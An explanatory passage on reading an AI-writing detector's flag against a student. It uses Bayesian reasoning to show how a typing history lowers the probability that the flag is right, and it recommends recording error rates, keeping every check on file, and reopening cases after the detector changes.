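If a history like this one is 20 times as common among students who wrote their own essays as among those who used AI, it lowers the probability that the flag is right from 91% to 33%. The school should be careful not to overestimate that ratio, because a student can retype AI text slowly and make changes along the way. If the history were only three times as common among honest students, the probability would still be 77%, and someone should keep investigating.

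The school should write down the error rates and the probability before it hears the student, so that nobody can adjust them later to suit the decision. It should also record every check, including those that went against the flag, and explain why it rejected any evidence. Lacombe replied to Newby that the professor's evidence met the university's standards, but gave no reason for discounting the other two detectors.

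The school could also use a file of such records to see whether the detector keeps flagging the same student and whether her other evidence keeps clearing her. When the maker releases a new version, the school could run the saved essays through it to see which old flags disappear. If one of those flags led to a punishment, the school should reopen the case, even if the student never appealed.
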